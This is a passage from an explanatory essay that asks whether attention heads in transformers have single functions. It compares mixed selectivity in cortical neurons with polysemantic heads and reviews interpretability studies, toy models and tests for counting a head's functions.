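The evidence conflicts most clearly for the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps animals weigh rewards. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes a heated conference session in 2023 where supporters of specialisation cited a 2019 rat study that found neurons tuned to variables such as confidence and reward. A second rat study in 2021 supported that finding.

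*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* (Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) found no sign of specialised neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, the researchers offered a monkey between zero and eight drops of juice, which it could earn by holding its gaze still for several seconds. The three main variables were the size of the offer, whether the monkey accepted, and the reward it could then expect. For each variable, the neurons' coefficients followed an ordinary bell curve. If the neurons were specialists, most coefficients would have been near zero and a few would have been very large. The 410 recorded units, some of which combined the signals of several neurons, responded to two or more variables about as often as expected if each variable's effect were independent of the others.

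*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* reports distinct groups of neurons in monkeys choosing between juices, so a difference between rats and monkeys does not fully explain why the results vary. The tasks, variables and statistical tests also differ between these studies, and no one has yet run the same task and test on both species.

Paninski, a senior author of the 43-region study, suggests another reason why specialists may seem more common than they are. Researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can miss quiet neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. This could explain some older reports of specialists, but it is a weaker objection to Yang and colleagues, whose probes recorded 23 to 43 neurons at a time.

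Some populations of neurons divide into distinct groups for one variable but mix others at random. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) reviews recordings from the parietal cortex of a paralysed patient who imagined or attempted movements of the left or right hand or shoulder. Different sets of neurons represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each set, neurons randomly mixed information about the side of the body and about whether the patient was imagining or attempting the movement. Researchers would have reported specialised neurons if they had varied only the body part, but random mixing if they had studied only the hand.

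### One task is a weak test

Posani and colleagues say their study's main limitation is that it relied on a single, fairly simple task. In simulated networks, complex tasks require distinct groups of units but simple ones do not, so recordings from several demanding tasks might reveal groups that this task could not. The mice had also practised the task extensively, which could matter because Wójcik and colleagues saw the preferences of prefrontal neurons change as monkeys learned a single rule.

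Vaccari and colleagues raise the opposite concern about individual neurons. A neuron that seems to respond to only one variable may be a mixed neuron that would respond to others in contexts nobody has tested. Both predictions could be right. If animals performed more tasks, researchers might find fewer pure neurons and more groups of neurons, each group with its own characteristic mixture of responses.

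Fusi, the other senior author, describes specialised neurons more carefully than the headlines do. He accepts that they exist but calls them "the exceptions". He told The Transmitter that categories often help scientists simplify and explain their work, but warned: "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons." Fusi helped to develop the theory that mixing is useful, so he is not a neutral judge, but his warning is about what a label omits, which is a narrower point than the claim that neurons have no functions.

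Generalist neurons also differ from one another. According to the Zuckerman Institute, the researchers could often tell which large division of the cortex a neuron came from by its pattern of responses alone.

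## Whether the neuroscience case applies to attention heads

Mixed selectivity in brains and polysemantic components in networks are easy to treat as one phenomenon. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who propose a common framework for neuroscience and interpretability, list "Mixed selectivity / Polysemanticity" as an issue that the two fields share. If the comparison holds for attention heads, the theory of Fusi and colleagues gives a reason to expect heads to do several jobs, and a reason to distrust their labels. The argument would run like this:

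1. Units that mix variables nonlinearly, in different ways, let a linear readout make more distinctions.
2. The parts of a transformer read linearly and need to make such distinctions.
3. A head in a transformer plays the role of a neuron in the brain.
4. Heads therefore probably mix variables, because mixing is useful.

The first premise is mathematical and holds for any kind of unit. The second is half true, and the third is mostly false. The conclusion also fits poorly with what the best-known multi-role heads do.

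### How much mixing a transformer needs

The parts of a transformer first read the residual stream linearly. An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of it before applying a nonlinearity. A head's queries, keys and values are also weighted sums of the residual stream, and so are the logits.

Transformers also need to respond to combinations of inputs. The one-layer models without MLPs that Elhage and colleagues studied wrongly raised the probability of "keep … in bay" because the separate effects of "keep" and "in" were added together. A unit that responded only to "keep" together with "in" could have prevented the error.

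But most heads have many layers after them, so a linear readout is a poor guide to what the rest of the model can extract. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector, which is added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, that steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these effects, so the results show what later layers can do with an activation, not what they usually do.

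There is also evidence that transformers avoid extra dimensions when they can. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The model saw only the token and was not told that there were five processes.

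To predict the next token well, the model must track the likely state of all five processes. It could use a joint representation, which covers every combination of states and needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, or a factored one, which needs only two dimensions for each process, or 10 in total. A population that mixed the processes as thoroughly as the monkeys' prefrontal neurons mixed objects and tasks would look like the joint representation.

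The trained models used the factored representation. About 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in their activations, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have required. Each process had its own subspace, at right angles to the others. The results were similar in a larger model whose 480-dimensional residual stream had more than enough room for the joint representation.

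A model doesn't need to represent combinations of independent processes, so that result alone is a lenient test. Shai and colleagues also tested processes that depended on one another, so that tracking them separately lost information. The models still learned a factored representation first, which lost some accuracy, and then gradually added dimensions.

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) finds that, in language models trained on ordinary text, the subspaces for variables that change independently within a text can overlap and need not be at right angles. The representations of these variables still combine additively, so the mixing is linear and gives a readout no advantage.

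### Where the nonlinearity comes from

A cortical neuron combines its inputs and applies a threshold to the result. A transformer divides these tasks between attention heads and MLP neurons. Suppose two heads bring the variables $S$ and $C$ to the same position without mixing them. An MLP neuron with a threshold of 1 then computes $S \cdot C$, as a cortical neuron would, so the heads only have to move the variables there.

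Heads can do some of this work when there is no MLP. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a model with one layer, two heads and no MLP, trained on a problem that depends on several earlier tokens. The model solves the problem perfectly. What its heads copy from one token depends on other tokens that they are not attending to, and the heads seem to implement nested "if … else" rules.

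Hsu and Xu (2026), in *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation*, make the division of labour precise. They consider a head that reads a string of bits with a fixed query, so that its attention depends only on whether each bit is 0 or 1. For two bits, the head outputs one vector for 00, another for 11, and a weighted average of the two for 01 and 10. A single head followed by a linear readout therefore cannot compute XOR, however many dimensions the head has, because no linear readout can separate a point on the line between two vectors from both of them. Hsu and Xu credit this observation to Viswanathan.

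An example needs only two heads, both reading a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose each head's value for a digit is the digit itself. Head A gives each 1 nine times as much attention weight as each 0, and head B gives each 0 nine times as much as each 1.

| Bits | Head A | Head B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Thresholding the difference at 0.4 gives XOR. Both heads are nonlinear mixers, with interaction terms of −0.8 and +0.8, and the readout depends on their nonlinearity. This is useful mixing in the neuroscientists' sense. But A approximately computes "or" and B approximately computes "and", so each head also has an accurate one-word label.

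An MLP would make these two heads unnecessary. A single head that averages the bits outputs 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one MLP neuron doubles this number, and another doubles it, subtracts 1 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The first neuron minus twice the second then gives 0, 1 and 0.

Hsu and Xu prove a general version of this trade-off. If a polynomial of degree $D$ reads the summed output of $H$ heads, computing the XOR of $n$ bits requires

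$$D \times H \geq n,$$

and any combination that satisfies the inequality is enough. For 12 bits, a linear readout ($D = 1$) needs 12 heads, but a readout of degree 3 needs only four. An MLP is not a polynomial, so the numbers do not carry over to real models. The direction of the trade-off probably does: the more nonlinearity comes after the heads, the less the heads have to supply.

A head can compare two positions, which an MLP can't do by itself because it processes only one position at a time. The head's attention score multiplies a query from the receiving position by a key from the source. In the mouse example, suppose the receiving position holds the fruit that the mouse finds and the source holds the smell, with banana as −1 and strawberry as +1. The product is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so a single head can solve the problem. Hsu and Xu's heads could not do this because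 their query was fixed.

Real heads make such comparisons, including one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from a country to a foreign city. Luger and colleagues found that a country's query vector points away from the key vectors of its own cities (average cosine similarity −0.47) and is nearly unrelated to the keys of cities elsewhere (+0.01). In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are mildly similar (+0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the relationship.

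How this head attends depends on the combination of country and city, so its response to the pair is nonlinear and mixed. Yet "attends to the city that doesn't belong" describes this part of its behaviour in one phrase. An induction head also has to match tokens at different positions, and it has a simple label. Mixing variables is most useful when a head compares positions, and there it gives no reason to reject a single label.

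### A head writes a vector

The premise that a head corresponds to a neuron is wrong mainly because the two produce different kinds of output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that "an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector" to the residual stream. If a neuron fires equally for French text and for line breaks, it adds the same vector in both cases, and later components cannot use that neuron to distinguish the two. This is why Fusi and colleagues could say that a mixed neuron's activity means nothing by itself.

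Each attention head in GPT-2 Small can write in up to 64 independent directions. A head could use two of them to write (1, 0) when it reads French text and (0, 1) when it reads a line break, and a linear readout could recover either signal from that head's output alone.

An attention head that carried two unrelated signals in two dimensions, at right angles, would be polysemantic without superposition, because the signals would not interfere. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, but a reader then has to look at several neurons to separate the features. A single head's output can be enough to separate them.

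In this respect a head is more like a small population of neurons than a single neuron. The advice to study populations instead of single neurons could therefore mean studying all the directions in which one head writes, and does not necessarily mean studying groups of heads.

Luger and colleagues say heads are harder to visualise than neurons because they have high rank, compose two circuits, and act across a whole context. Although a head writes a vector, its QK circuit gives each pair of positions only one attention weight, which resembles the activity of a neuron. Several unrelated pairs of features can raise this weight, and the weight alone is not enough to tell which pair did. All the head's functions at a given position must also share the same set of weights.

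Hsu and Xu show that this sharing can make easy tasks harder. One head followed by a linear readout can easily find either the smallest or the largest number in a list. Suppose the same head has to support both tasks. If it gives larger numbers more attention, the smallest number receives little weight, so its value vector has to stand out clearly from those of all the larger numbers. If it gives larger numbers less attention, the largest number has the same problem. An irregular pattern of weights would not remove the problem, because a classical theorem guarantees that any long sequence of weights contains a fairly long rising or falling subsequence.

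For lists of $n$ integers drawn from a large enough range, Hsu and Xu prove that either the dimension of the shared head's value vectors or their numerical precision must grow at least roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. With two heads, one for each task, a dimension that grows with the logarithm of the range is enough. The proof assumes exact answers, a single layer and a linear readout, so it does not show how any actual language model behaves. But it does show that specialised heads can need much less dimension or precision than a shared head when both tasks must be done at the same position.

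### Different jobs on different inputs

The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 largely avoids this drawback because it performs its functions at different tokens. But this separation also removes the benefit that neuroscientists attribute to mixing.

That benefit depends on the variables occurring in every combination. Let $S$ be 1 if the current token is a line break, and let $C$ be 1 if it ends a year. A plain line break never ends a year, so there are only three conditions, and neither $r_{11}$ nor the interaction term exists. Two pure units would place the three conditions at the corners of a triangle, and a straight line can separate any corners of a triangle from the rest. All $2^3 = 8$ classifications are therefore already available without nonlinear mixing.

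The same probably applies to head 10.2 in GPT-2 Small, which copies digits in one kind of text and helps with the characters of web links in another. When researchers find a head with several jobs, it usually does those jobs on different inputs. To find evidence of useful mixing, they would have to test heads on inputs where two variables are both present and vary independently.

Some variables do meet that condition. For example, the topic of a text and the identity of the previous token are both defined at almost every position, and a head could respond to particular combinations of them. The studies that found multi-role heads sorted each head's behaviours into kinds but did not measure interactions between variables, so they do not show how common such responses are.

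### Independent computations in shared heads

If heads often do unrelated jobs without gaining flexibility from it, something else must explain why. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies transformers in a setting where the right computation is known in advance. The training data came from several independent processes, as in the work of Shai and colleagues. The model must update its estimate of each process separately, and it represents those estimates in subspaces at right angles to one another, so one might expect each process to get its own head.

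The task determines only the sum of what all the heads write into each subspace, so the heads can divide the work in many ways. A head may specialise in one process, several heads may combine to handle one, or a single head may contribute to several. The study finds that the outcome depends on the number of heads, the course of training and the generator's spectrum, which roughly describes how quickly old tokens stop being informative about each process.

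Suppose two heads attend to an important token with weights of 0.8 and 0.4. The heads' OV circuits multiply the information about a process by gains $g_1$ and $g_2$ before adding it to that process's subspace. If the correct update needs a total contribution of 1, the only requirement is

$$0.8\,g_1 + 0.4\,g_2 = 1.$$

The gains (1.25, 0), (0, 2.5) and (0.75, 1) all satisfy it, and so do infinitely many others. With two processes, A and B, that both need this token, the model could choose any of these arrangements:

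| Arrangement | Gains for A | Gains for B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each head has one job | (1.25, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Both heads do both jobs | (0.75, 1) | (0.75, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Head 1 does both jobs | (1.25, 0) | (1.25, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The predictions are identical in every row. A researcher who labelled the heads would find two specialists in the first model, two polysemantic heads in the second, and one polysemantic head and one idle head in the third. The mixing neither helps nor harms this computation.

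The ICML study introduces a measure called effective subspace attention to avoid this ambiguity. It combines the attention weights with the OV circuits into one number, summed over heads, that measures how strongly a source token contributes to a chosen subspace. In the example, this number is the left side of the equation, and it equals 1 for both processes in all three models. An individual head's attention pattern may look unintelligible even when the combined quantity matches the theory.

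Real models have less freedom than the example suggests, because a head applies the same gain to every token it attends to. Suppose an older token should contribute 0.5, and the heads attend to it with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The gains must then also satisfy $0.1\,g_1 + 0.3\,g_2 = 0.5$. Only the gains (0.5, 1.5) satisfy both equations, so both heads have to contribute. If A and B need the same pattern of influence from the past, both heads serve both processes. Training could avoid this by changing the attention weights, for example by giving one head weights in the required ratio of two to one. But with more distinct patterns than heads, some sharing is unavoidable, which may be why the number of heads and the spectrum matter.

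### Useful, economical or accidental

There are now three explanations for why a head might do unrelated jobs. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | With more heads available | On retraining from a new random start | If training forces each head to do one job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing is useful | Mixing persists | Similar amount of mixing | Performance falls, even with extra heads |
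| Sharing saves parameters | Mixing declines | Similar amount of mixing | Performance falls unless the model gets more heads |
| Nothing in the task prevents it | Mixing may persist | Different heads share different jobs | Performance barely changes |

The usefulness explanation has the least direct support. In the ICML study, the processes were independent, so the probability of a token was the product of the probabilities of its symbols. Because logits are logarithms, the model could add a separate contribution for each process and never needed a nonlinear combination of two processes. A need for the distinctions that nonlinear mixing provides therefore does not explain why its heads sometimes handled more than one process.

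Saving parameters is more plausible. The effect of the number of heads in the ICML study suggests this, as does Elhelo and Geva's comparison, in which smaller models tended to put more relations on one head. The number of directions in a head's matrices does not set a firm limit on sharing either. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) suggests that a head of rank $r$ can recognise more than $r$ concepts if each concept uses a combination of a few directions. That would be superposition within a head, and it would cause some interference.

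The third explanation, that the task leaves the division of labour open, predicts that retrained models will differ in their heads but not in what the heads jointly produce. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compares heads across training runs that began from different random weights. Heads in the middle layers were the least similar between runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable, as expected if training constrains the heads' combined output more than their individual contributions. In deeper layers, the unstable heads were also more important to the model than other heads in the same layer, so the instability is not confined to unimportant heads. However, heads might differ between runs in ways unrelated to how many functions they perform.

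Economy and accident are hard to separate, because training often includes weight decay, a mild penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty can favour one arrangement over another that works equally well. In the two-head example, a gain is the product of a number in $W_V$ and a number in $W_O$. The penalty for a gain of $g$ is smallest when each number is $\sqrt{g}$, which gives $g + g = 2g$. If each process passes through its own dimension of the value vector, the penalty is 7.5 for the first arrangement in the table of gains, 7 for the second and 5 for the third. Weight decay therefore favours giving both jobs to the head that already attends most strongly to the right token. A model could end up with a polysemantic head even if it had an idle one.

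This is a calculation about a toy model, not an observation, and it assumes that both jobs need the same attention pattern. It fits one finding of the stability study, that weight decay made heads considerably more similar across runs, as we would expect if weight decay acts as a tie-breaking penalty.

Having one head perform several functions probably saves parameters when heads are scarce and happens by default when the functions are compatible. Neither explanation implies that a polysemantic head does anything more sophisticated than two specialized heads would.

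### Artificial neurons may be less mixed than they seemed

In a transformer, the closest counterpart of a biological neuron is an MLP neuron. Several studies from late 2026 challenge the view, held until recently by most interpretability researchers, that MLP neurons are thoroughly polysemantic.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and researchers could not yet explain 2% to 4%. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

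Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. Weak activations are usually responses to related topics. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

On this account, much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that gradually come to respond to more inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron's final behavior might call its triggers unrelated.

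Cammarata also trained an image model at a range of sizes, the largest 300 times the smallest. The smaller networks used broader concepts rather than putting unrelated ones on the same neuron. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This matters for the parameter-saving explanation because it shows that a shortage of units can lead to units with one general function instead of several unrelated ones. A shortage of heads might have the same effect, although the pressure toward general functions is stronger for a neuron, because it must write the same vector each time.

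In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a more technical study of another Qwen model. They traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, then grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

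In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's predictions as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes "John".

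These results weaken the analogy from the brain in one way, because even the units that most resemble biological neurons seem to mix unrelated things less than researchers had assumed. They do not show that nonlinear mixing is rare or useless. A neuron that fires only when a text is about the Gospels and includes a question about authorship combines two variables nonlinearly but still has one function. The findings are consistent with MLP neurons forming useful combinations that each have a readable label.

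They also don't settle how many jobs a head has. The neuron that adds "John" can serve two unrelated topics only because both need the same output. By contrast, a head can write one thing for a year and something unrelated for a line break, so it could have many jobs even in a model whose neurons each had one. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, likewise expects different answers for different parts of a transformer, with overlapping features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression much more.

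The neuron findings are also still in dispute. Tigges and colleagues reported that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's expert neurons, which the model uses selectively for different tokens, and raise its loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a single job. The group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure itself.

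### An experiment that would show useful mixing in heads

Researchers can remove the mixing in a transformer and observe the effect, whereas in the monkey studies they could only observe that mixing weakened when the animals made mistakes.

The experiment needs a task in which a language model must combine two yes/no variables, $S$ and $C$, stated at different places in the prompt, such as deciding whether two people ordered the same drink. All four combinations should appear equally often across the prompts. For each head, the researcher averages the output vector at the last position in each condition, then computes the interaction term, $I$, from the four averages, as for a neuron's firing rates.

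Subtracting $I/4$ from the head's output in conditions 11 and 00, and adding $I/4$ in conditions 10 and 01, removes the interaction without changing the head's average response to each variable. For the two XOR heads, this changes head A's outputs from 0, 0.9 and 1 to 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, and head B's from 0, 0.1 and 1 to −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Head A's output is then 0.4 higher than head B's for every input. A readout could still count the ones from either head but could no longer compute XOR.

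In a language model, the researcher would apply this change to all the heads in a layer, then check whether the model can still tell if the drinks match and whether it can still report each person's order. As a control, the researcher could shift the same outputs by vectors of the same length in random directions. If only the matching judgement fails, and only when the researcher removes the interaction, the model relies on nonlinear mixing in its heads.

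That would not show that mixing is better than the alternatives, since the model might have learned to do the same work in its MLPs instead. In a second stage, the researcher would train new models from scratch with a penalty on the size of $I$, some with extra heads and some with wider MLPs. To test flexibility, the researcher would freeze each model and train linear readouts of the heads' combined output on new classifications of the same variables. The tests would include conditions left out of the readouts' training.

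If the penalised models were worse at predicting text or learning new tasks, and neither extra heads nor wider MLPs made up the difference, the neuroscientists' argument would apply to heads. If wider MLPs did make up the difference, the heads had only been doing work that MLP neurons could do as well. If the penalised models did just as well without any additions, the mixing was incidental.

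## When several behaviours count as one function

Any attention head can be given a single function if the description is broad enough. "Moves information from earlier tokens to later ones" is true of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. Narrow enough descriptions can give one head many functions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features of that model's heads with rules such as "active if the current token is 'then' and 'If' came earlier". Most features took around 100 such rules, joined by "or", to describe well. If each rule counted as a function, a head with only ten features would have about a thousand functions.

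Researchers also use the word "monosemantic", the opposite of polysemantic, in several senses. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, presented at ICML in 2026, lists five tests in current use, which check whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays a single causal role, or is hard to split into smaller parts. The same unit can pass one test and fail another. The paper argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to one variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Researchers who choose different levels can therefore still disagree about whether the same head is monosemantic.

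### Roles and operations

Neuroscientists who use brain imaging have the same problem. One region at the base of the left hemisphere is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards, so researchers labelled it as the region for recognising written words. But it is also active when people name pictures or colours, or read braille. In 2005, Price and Friston proposed that such regions seem to do many things only because their labels are too specific. They suggested the label "sensorimotor integration" for this one.

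Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, replies that this label is true but too vague. Nearly all of the cortex integrates perception and movement, so the label can't explain why reading activates this region rather than another. It is also hard to think of a theory of reading that the label would rule out.

Some broad labels are more informative than "sensorimotor integration", which determines almost nothing about a component's output. Klein describes a subroutine that computes Fourier transforms. One program uses it in compressing images and another in separating audio channels. The label "converts a signal into its frequencies" covers both uses and determines the output for any input.

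The subroutine performs one operation but has two roles. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function by its role, which is whatever the part contributes to a capacity of the larger system, according to a good explanation of that capacity. The heart's function is to pump, because pumping helps to explain how the blood carries food and oxygen. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise doesn't help to explain circulation. If an assembly line makes several products, a worker on it may have a different function for each.

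If each role counts as a function, head 5.5 in GPT-2 Small has at least two. It helps to predict the next token in repeated text, and in IOI sentences later heads use its output to locate a name. Yet it may be performing the same induction operation in both cases. Counting roles would give almost every useful head several functions, so the disagreement over whether heads have one function makes more sense if it is about operations.

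Cummins's account is still useful for deciding which behaviours not to count as functions. Many heads attend to the first token of a text when they aren't doing anything else. If nothing later in the model depends on this behaviour, it is like the noise a heart makes and shouldn't count as a second function.

Cummins also argues that such an explanation is more interesting if the parts' capacities are simpler than the system's and different in type. "This head selects the right answer" meets neither condition, because it explains a model's ability to answer questions by giving a head the same ability. "This head copies whatever earlier layers have marked as the answer" is better, since copying is simpler than answering.

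### Three tests for a single operation

One test is whether the QK and OV circuits work in the same way in each behaviour. This needs a standard for "the same way", and Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Progress on Attention*, offer a mathematical one. They tried to replace an attention layer with many simple heads, and considered charging each head a penalty for complexity:

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \times \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1.$$

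Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The nuclear norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. To count a head's functions, we can ask how many heads would together perform the same computation with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose $\beta = 0.75$ and each circuit of a head has four terms of strength 1. Both norms are 4, so the penalty is $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. If the head stores four unrelated associations, such as "keep … in mind", each association needs only one term from each circuit. Four separate heads would then have a penalty of 1 each, for a total of 4.

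Now suppose the head performs induction, and any of the four tokens it matches may be followed by any of the four tokens it copies. If we split it into four heads that each match one token, each must still be able to copy all four, which incurs a penalty of $4^{0.75} \approx 2.83$ per head. The simplest possible heads would each handle one combination of matched and copied tokens, so we would need 16 of them.

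| What the original head does | Penalty as one head | As four heads | As sixteen heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated associations | 8 | **4** | – |
| Induction with four tokens | **8** | 11.3 | 16 |

The penalty favours counting the associations as separate functions and induction as one. In effect, behaviours belong to one function if anything the head can match can be paired with anything it can copy.

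Jermyn and colleagues chose this penalty because it gives these answers, so the penalty makes an intuition precise but doesn't justify it. They also had trouble training the replacement layer, and the results were messy. With other methods, they looked for a gap between behaviours that move one dimension of information and those that move many, but found a smooth spectrum. Some real heads may therefore have no clear number of functions.

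Another test is whether the head's weights map two inputs to similar vectors. Suppose one feature points in the direction (1, 0) and another in the direction (0, 1), and $W_K$ adds the two coordinates. Both features then produce the same key, so the difference between them doesn't affect where the head attends, however different they look to a person. The head's outputs for them might still differ, because $W_V$ is a separate matrix, so this test has to cover both the QK and OV circuits.

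The last test is whether one description predicts what the head does in new cases. It must be possible for those cases to prove the description wrong. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) describes using a language model to write a Python program for each head that predicts its attention pattern from the text alone. The researchers scored each program on new stories by its overlap with the real pattern. They compared the predicted and real weights for each pair of tokens, then divided the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones. The best programs averaged 69% overlap in GPT-2 Small and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

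They also replaced the heads' attention patterns in the models with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs for the wrong kind of head raised it by more than 1,000% when only 5% to 10% of heads were replaced, so this test can detect a bad description.

However, a good score can hide a second job. "Attend to the first token" was the best description of many heads, though Hayes and colleagues note that some of these occasionally do something else. Suppose a head attends only to the first token at 95 positions out of 100 and only to other tokens at the remaining five. A program that always predicts the first token scores

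$$\frac{95}{95 + 5 \times 2} \approx 90\%,$$

whether the head does one job at those five positions or three. A better test would give more weight to the positions where the head affects the model's output.

A list of behaviours can also score well. "Joins years, joins long words, or attends to the previous line break" would predict most of what the line width head does. A researcher can test whether a description is more than a list by leaving out one kind of case when writing it, then checking whether it predicts that case. Someone who had seen only the years and long words might write "joins the pieces of a split string", which would not predict attention between line breaks. But someone who knew copy suppression only from sentences about Mary and John could have predicted that head 10.7 would act like an induction head in reverse on repeated strings.

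### The fuzzy induction head

In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found a head that performs ordinary induction and also matches rhymes. In one poem, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" hasn't appeared before, so this cannot be induction on identical tokens.

The researchers broke down the attention score into pairs of query and key features. In the strongest pair, the query feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raised the probability of a line break, just as in ordinary induction.

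The two behaviours differ only in how strict the match is, which is good evidence for a single operation. "Find what followed something similar, and copy it" describes both, but "similar" needs a definition. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match opposites, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. If "similar" could mean any of these, the label would fit almost any induction head and predict little about this one. "Sounds similar" is more useful because it makes testable predictions, such as that the head will attend from "gleam" to the line break after "team" more than to the one after "glow".

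The standard score for finding induction heads counts only identical tokens, so it would miss the rhymes. A researcher who relied on this score could mistake the rhymes for a second function.

### The answer selection head

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) first studied this head in multiple-choice questions. They asked Claude Haiku 3.5 when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Earlier parts of the model activate a "correct answer" feature at 1945. A small group of heads then attends to that option and copies the letter B. The researchers confirmed this mechanism by weakening the feature at option B and adding it to the other options.

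Luger and colleagues looked at the examples of ordinary text that activated the head most strongly. These included a sentiment classification task and a conversation between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case they examined, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched a feature for "about to produce this kind of content" with one that marked the content as relevant.

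These cases have the same structure but use different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice never occurs with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one function or many functions that follow a common template.

The head's weights support the view that it has one function. The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that produced similar keys. The closest ones also marked relevant content, often outside multiple-choice questions. These features are almost at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the similarity comes from the head. The same was true of its queries. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a feature for years in the line width head, the closest features were all about years.

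Luger and colleagues think this head probably has one function, but they examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test. The word "relevant" is the problem, because a researcher can find a reason to apply it to anything the head attends to. The label could become as vague as "sensorimotor integration".

One solution would be to define relevance without looking at where the head attends. A researcher could list the features that produce keys similar to the one for "correct answer", then predict that the head will attend to tokens where those features are active, in kinds of text nobody has examined. Strong attention to tokens where none of the features is active would count against the label.

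Kamath and colleagues studied another group of heads whose broad label already has an independent standard. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, these "concordance heads" attended from "yellow" to "banana". When they asked whether it is red, a different group, the "discordance heads", attended instead. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

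The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The label "checks whether two things agree" covers both colours and sums. We know whether a banana is yellow without consulting the model, so we could test the label on a new kind of fact and find that it fails. Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to find out which kinds of fact the heads can check.

### The same-set suppression head

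The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from a country to a foreign city is the hardest of the three to describe. Luger and colleagues got their first clue from a text about basketball, in which the head attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In sentences they wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia.

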